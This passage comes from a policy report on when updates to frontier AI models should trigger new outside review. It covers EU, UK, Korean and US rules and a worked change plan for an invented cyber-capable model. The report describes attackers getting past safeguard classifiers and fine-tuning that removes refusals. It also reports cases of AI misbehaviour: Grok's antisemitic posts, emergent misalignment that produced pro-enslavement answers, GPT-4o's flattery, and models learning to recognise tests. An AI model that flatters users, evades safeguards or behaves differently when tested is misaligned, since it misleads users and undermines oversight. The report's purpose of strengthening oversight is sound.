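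In many countries, the government doesn't decide whether a model can be released. In the United Kingdom, AISI tests models by agreement with developers, who then decide for themselves. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, doesn't require permission either. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, have to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

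## Deciding which later changes need a new review

Developers keep changing frontier models after release, so someone has to decide when a change makes the earlier evidence out of date. If a regulator asks for new reviews too rarely, customers use a model that no outsider has examined. Asking too often leaves reviewers little time for the dangerous changes because they spend it on trivial ones.

### What can change after a test

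In the hypothetical cyber case, the model completed 5.5% of the 200 hard tasks with its safeguards on and 45% with them off. These results are for one configuration, and the developer can change almost every part of it.

New weights are the most obvious change. For example, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview could complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, which the first version never did. Compressing the same weights to save money can matter too. Compression lowered the score of the model that Schnabl and colleagues tested on secure hardware. That drop may be harmless, but compression could also weaken a model's refusals.

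A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour within minutes. In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for its Grok bot on the social network X, and the bot began posting antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler. xAI said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model, so a reviewer who checked only the weights would have missed the change.

Changes to the safeguards do not change the model's skill, but they affect how much of it an attacker can use. In the invented case, a perfect classifier would limit attackers to at most 5.5% of the tasks, while a useless one would let them reach 45%. A small adjustment to reduce false alarms could put the attackers' success rate anywhere between those figures.

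Tools and agent software can raise a model's ability without further training. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model scored 88.9% on a mathematics competition by itself and 98.4% when it could run Python code. AISI's list of changes that call for fresh tests includes new tools and longer context windows, which let a model work with more text at once.

The computing budget for each answer has a similar effect. Mythos Preview, for instance, was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit. If a developer doubles the time its model is allowed to spend on a problem, the old score may be too low even though the model and its tools haven't changed.

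A change in who can use the model doesn't affect its evaluation score, but it can make the score less reassuring. A developer might reasonably let 50 vetted power companies use a model that completes 10% of hard attacks. If the developer then opens the model to ten million anonymous customers, some of them will be attackers, and they can try as often as they like.

Customers can also change the model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A customer could cause this kind of damage by accident, and the developer's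 tests of the original model would not detect it. AISI therefore recommends testing when a developer first offers fine-tuning, rather than waiting to see what customers do with it.

### Released weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses control over all these changes. Anyone can leave out the classifier, write a new system prompt, connect other tools and train away the refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make people delete the old one.

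Reviewers of an open model therefore have to anticipate changes. In the invented case, the reviewer should largely ignore the 11 tasks completed with safeguards on and start from the 45%. The reviewer should then estimate how much higher a capable outsider could push that figure with further training. OpenAI tried to answer this kind of question for gpt-oss by making a deliberately dangerous version of the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, also calls for developers to use safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks and suit the way they plan to release the model.

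Even a thorough worst-case test becomes outdated as outsiders get better training data and agent software. Results from testing the model again a year later can be used to warn power companies about what attackers can now do and to help the developer decide whether to publish its next model, although retesting won't remove the current model from anyone's computer. The developer can't see what people do with the model on their own machines, but it can watch software repositories, known malware and public forums, which the chapter lists among its examples of monitoring.

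### Reviewing every update

The simplest rule would be to repeat the whole review after each change. Suppose a developer updates its model every two weeks and each review takes 30 days. A year's 26 updates would then need 780 days of review, and one team working every day of the year would finish only 12 of the 26 reviews.

Three review teams could keep up with one developer's updates, but each update would reach customers a month late, when two newer ones would already be waiting. Five developers on the same schedule would create 3,900 days of review work, enough for 11 teams, and few people can do this work well.

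The delay could itself be dangerous. If attackers find a way past the classifier, a 30-day review of the repair gives them another 30 days to use it. Developers would also have a reason to combine changes into a few large updates, which would make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

### Which changes the law treats as important

Legislators have tried to separate important changes from trivial ones, and two changes that need little or no training illustrate how well they have done. In the first, the developer of the hypothetical model gives it a tool for running code, which requires no training. In the second, a different company obtains the weights and fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples to remove its refusals.

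The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to repeat their conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the FDA's change plans.

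This definition depends on what a change does, so it could cover both the tool and the missing refusals. But being good at hacking does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk system. The rule would apply if, for example, someone built the invented model into a safety component of a power grid. It would then protect the grid, but not the people an attacker might target with the original chatbot.

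The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguish between changes made by a model's original developer and changes made by anyone else. Anything the original developer does to the model after the start of its main training run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. For models with systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce risk throughout that lifecycle, so it can't avoid these duties by arguing that an update is minor.

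Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10²⁵ operations.

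The fine-tuning in the example would fall far below this threshold. Suppose the model has 400 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand examples of 2,000 tokens each make 20 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The company would have to do about two million times as much training to reach the threshold.

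The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers only in exceptional cases, when they pass the one-third threshold, and that most fine-tuning stays outside the rules. The guidelines aren't legally binding, however, and the Commission could argue that removing the refusals significantly changes the risk and that the threshold is only indicative. It expects few modifications to reach one third at present. It chose that threshold partly because it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. By that reasoning, the original developer is left to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is difficult once strangers have the weights.

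If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer might have to treat their changes as its own. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and the developer usually keeps that control in this case.

The code of practice deals with the new tool much better. Developers that sign it must update their Model Report when something materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's examples include further training, additional tools, more computing per answer, serious incidents and better testing methods. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an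 exception applies, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

A developer that signed the code would therefore have to reassess the invented model before adding the tool. The weak point is the word "materially", because the developer decides whether it applies to a change. If the developer describes the tool as a convenience for spreadsheet users, the AI Office may not hear about it until the next report. The office also doesn't approve the update. It gets the report within five business days after the developer signs off internally, and sometimes up to 15 business days later than that.

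In the United States, the American AI Security Act would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access for review before the first release and again before deployment "following substantial modifications". MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations.

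Much would depend on which changes count as substantial. The New Jersey 101.5 article *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the bill as requiring reviews before "new versions" are released. If officials went by version numbers, a developer could add the code-execution tool without changing the model's name. If they went by training compute, neither of the low-compute changes would count. A broad definition would include both but would bring back the problem of the 780 days. The bill also lets the developer release the new version if the government doesn't finish its review in time.

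Two other proposals in Congress also refer to substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Giving a model a new tool would not add to that total. The draft Great American AI Act would require a transparency report by the time a substantially modified frontier model is released, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A report published on the same day as the model would inform the public but leave no time to object before release.

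### A change plan for the invented model

A predetermined change plan could do better by sorting changes according to how they might affect the safety case. The developer would write the plan, and the outside reviewer would approve it along with the first release. The limits below are invented, and a real reviewer would want a reason for each.

| | Free to make | Short witnessed retest | Full review |
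|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Interface; wording of the system prompt that doesn't concern refusals or permissions | Retrained classifier; new refusal instructions; compressed weights; fine-tuning on up to 50 million tokens without security material; up to twice the computing budget per answer | New base model; larger or security-related fine-tuning; any tool that runs code or reaches the internet; more than twice the budget; fewer account checks; a fine-tuning service; released weights |
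| Check | New configuration record and an automatic run of the 200 tasks | Three days: the 200 tasks with safeguards on and off, 500 secret attack prompts, and two days of attacks by outside specialists | 30 days, starting with the safety case and test plan |
| Moves up a level if | 18 or more tasks completed | 18 or more completed with safeguards on; 110 or more with them off; more than five attack prompts get through; or a specialist finds a general way past the safeguards | – |
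| Who agrees to release | The developer | The witness | The approver |

The limit is 18 because scores vary by chance. A model whose true success rate is still 5.5% will complete 12 or more of the 200 tasks in about 42% of runs, so a limit of 12 would send nearly half of all harmless changes for a retest. The same model will complete 18 or more in only about 3% of runs. If a change has raised the true rate to 12%, the score will reach 18 in about 93% of runs, so about one run in 14 will miss the problem.

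The developer should always compare a new version with the one the reviewer approved, not with the previous update. Otherwise ten updates could each add one percentage point, and none would look worth reporting. The FDA guards against this kind of gradual drift when a manufacturer compares a new device with an existing one.

The plan must also expire after six months, or earlier if someone publishes much better agent software. The developer should then have a full review, even if it has changed nothing. If the developer can't decide which column a change belongs in, the change should go in the stricter one.

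If 16 of a year's 26 updates needed no review, eight needed a short retest and two needed a full review, the work would take outside reviewers 84 days. One team could do that and still have time to investigate unexpected results.

### Three changes under the plan

The developer first retrains the classifier because it has been blocking too many paying customers. This calls for a short retest. The hash of the model's weights hasn't changed, so the witness can skip the run with safeguards off. With safeguards on, the model completes 13 of the 200 tasks, well within the limit. But 14 of the 500 secret prompts now get through, compared with five before. The tasks didn't reveal this because their requests are worded plainly, while those in the secret prompts are disguised.

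The developer can now accept a full review or repair the classifier. It chooses the repair. Afterward, four of the prompts get through and the specialists find no general method, so the witness agrees to the release. The whole process takes about a week. A regulator that looked only at the score on the 200 tasks would have accepted the first attempt.

Next, the developer adds the code-execution tool. The weights are again unchanged, but this change goes straight to a full review because it undermines the safety case. The original tests measured what the model could do by writing code, but now it can run an attack, read the error message and try again. The reviewer adds tasks that need several rounds of trial and error.

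The model with the tool completes 31 of the original 200 tasks. The developer had agreed that 30 or more would refute its claim, so the approver refuses the release. The developer then restricts the tool to a sealed environment and has the classifier read the code before it runs. The score falls to 10, which supports the claim again, and the approver allows the tool only for checked accounts.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on 20 million tokens of customer-service conversations, which nobody expects to affect hacking. In the short retest, the model completes 92 tasks with safeguards off, about the same as before, but 21 with them on. It is no better at cyber attacks, but it has apparently lost some of its trained refusals while learning to help customers. Because 21 is above the limit, the developer must either accept a full review or withdraw the checkpoint and train it again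 with examples of refusals mixed in.

This procedure would not work if customers did the fine-tuning themselves, because 5,000 customers could produce 5,000 checkpoints. The approver would have to judge the fine-tuning service instead of each checkpoint. The approver could require the developer to screen the training data, run the 200 tasks automatically on every customer's version, and keep the classifier outside the weights, where customers can't alter it.

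### How well each kind of oversight copes with change

Of the practices used in older industries, design review probably transfers best to frontier AI. A reviewer can read a change plan before anyone makes the changes, as the FDA does, and can ask what would make the developer stop. The reviewer has to consider a range of configurations instead of one design, and also has to examine the rule for deciding which changes need a new review, because a dangerous change that is misclassified gets almost no scrutiny. In the 737 MAX case, a revised limit never reached some of the engineers who needed it.

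Every change to a model's weights needs a broad retest, however narrow its purpose, because nobody can predict which behaviours fine-tuning will leave unchanged. In the customer-service example, a developer that repeated only the customer-service tests would have missed the lost refusals. Reviewers therefore can't use aviation's method for software changes, in which engineers trace the affected code and repeat only the relevant tests.

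Confirming that a product matches its record is easier for software than for landing gear, because a computer can compare hashes at every update. A witness need not attend each update, and it would make more sense to check a sample without telling the developer which ones, much as FAA staff do not disclose which delegated findings they will examine. Witnessing fails to catch changes outside the developer's control, such as the publication of a new jailbreak, because the configuration can still match the record.

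Independent testing becomes more valuable when a model changes often, because testers who already have working access can run a short test quickly. But unlike a landing gear drop test, a model test becomes less reliable with reuse. A developer that sees the results of the same 500 secret prompts 20 times will gradually fit its classifier to them, even without seeing the prompts. A model trained on records of earlier tests may also learn to recognise later ones. Testers therefore need to replace their tasks regularly. Because the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, testers should run both sets on the approved version before comparing scores.

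Approval needs the largest changes. The powers to refuse a release and to attach conditions work for any product. But a type certificate approves a fixed design with no expiry date, which makes little sense for a model whose behaviour may change in a fortnight. An approver could instead permit a set of changes for a limited period, as authorities do when they certify a car maker's update process under UN Regulation 156. That regulation's three-year period would be far too long for a frontier model. For released weights, approval works only once, before publication.

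### Approving the process and watching the model

Some proposals go further and would have outsiders approve how a developer works and then monitor the results, rather than approve individual models. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines an assessment as a licensed organisation's review of a large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it detects. An assessor could complete that review without testing the latest model.

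The main argument for this approach is that the developer can make changes every day without waiting for anyone. It could also cover models that employees use before release, which a review of finished products leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says outside assessments complement internal processes but don't replace them, and are particularly valuable when a model is near a dangerous capability threshold or relies on new kinds of safeguards. The forum represents the companies that would be assessed, but its point about where to use scarce evaluators is sensible.

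Apollo Research accepts that outsiders can't match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs. But it argues that recognising a model that secretly works against its developer takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist evaluator could spread the cost of those skills over several companies. Apollo thinks this would work only if such assessments became normal, rather than something a single cooperative developer allowed.

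Monitoring can also provide evidence that no test before release could. Under the code of practice, developers should collect reports from users, offer rewards for finding flaws and look for patterns of misuse. Unless the model counts as similarly safe to an approved one, they should also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning text where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluators could therefore keep testing the model as it changes, on much better terms than most have now.

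Rare misuse is hard to spot. Suppose customers hold 50 million conversations with the model each week, and 50 of these are serious attempts to plan an attack. A monitor that detects 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 will raise about 50,000 alarms a week, of which 45 are real. Further automatic checks can filter out false alarms, but each check will probably discard some of the 45 real ones.

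The more serious objection is that a sound process can still produce a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. By OpenAI's account, the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update within days. An auditor who checked beforehand whether OpenAI had a reasonable process and followed it might well have been satisfied.

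That failure was also a best case for monitoring, because OpenAI noticed the problem and could restore the old version. Monitoring works when harm builds up slowly and the developer can undo the change. It would not have helped if the update had given one user working instructions for a pathogen on the first day, or if OpenAI had published the weights.

The choice between approving a process and approving a model should therefore depend on whether the developer could reverse the change before it did serious harm. For a reworded system prompt or a slightly different classifier, an approved process with good monitoring is probably enough. A new base model, a tool that can act on other people's computers or a release of weights justifies a hold point, even if it delays the developer by a month. Monitoring also needs someone outside the company who sees the alarms and can order a return to the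 last approved version. Otherwise the developer will again decide alone whether its product is too risky to sell.
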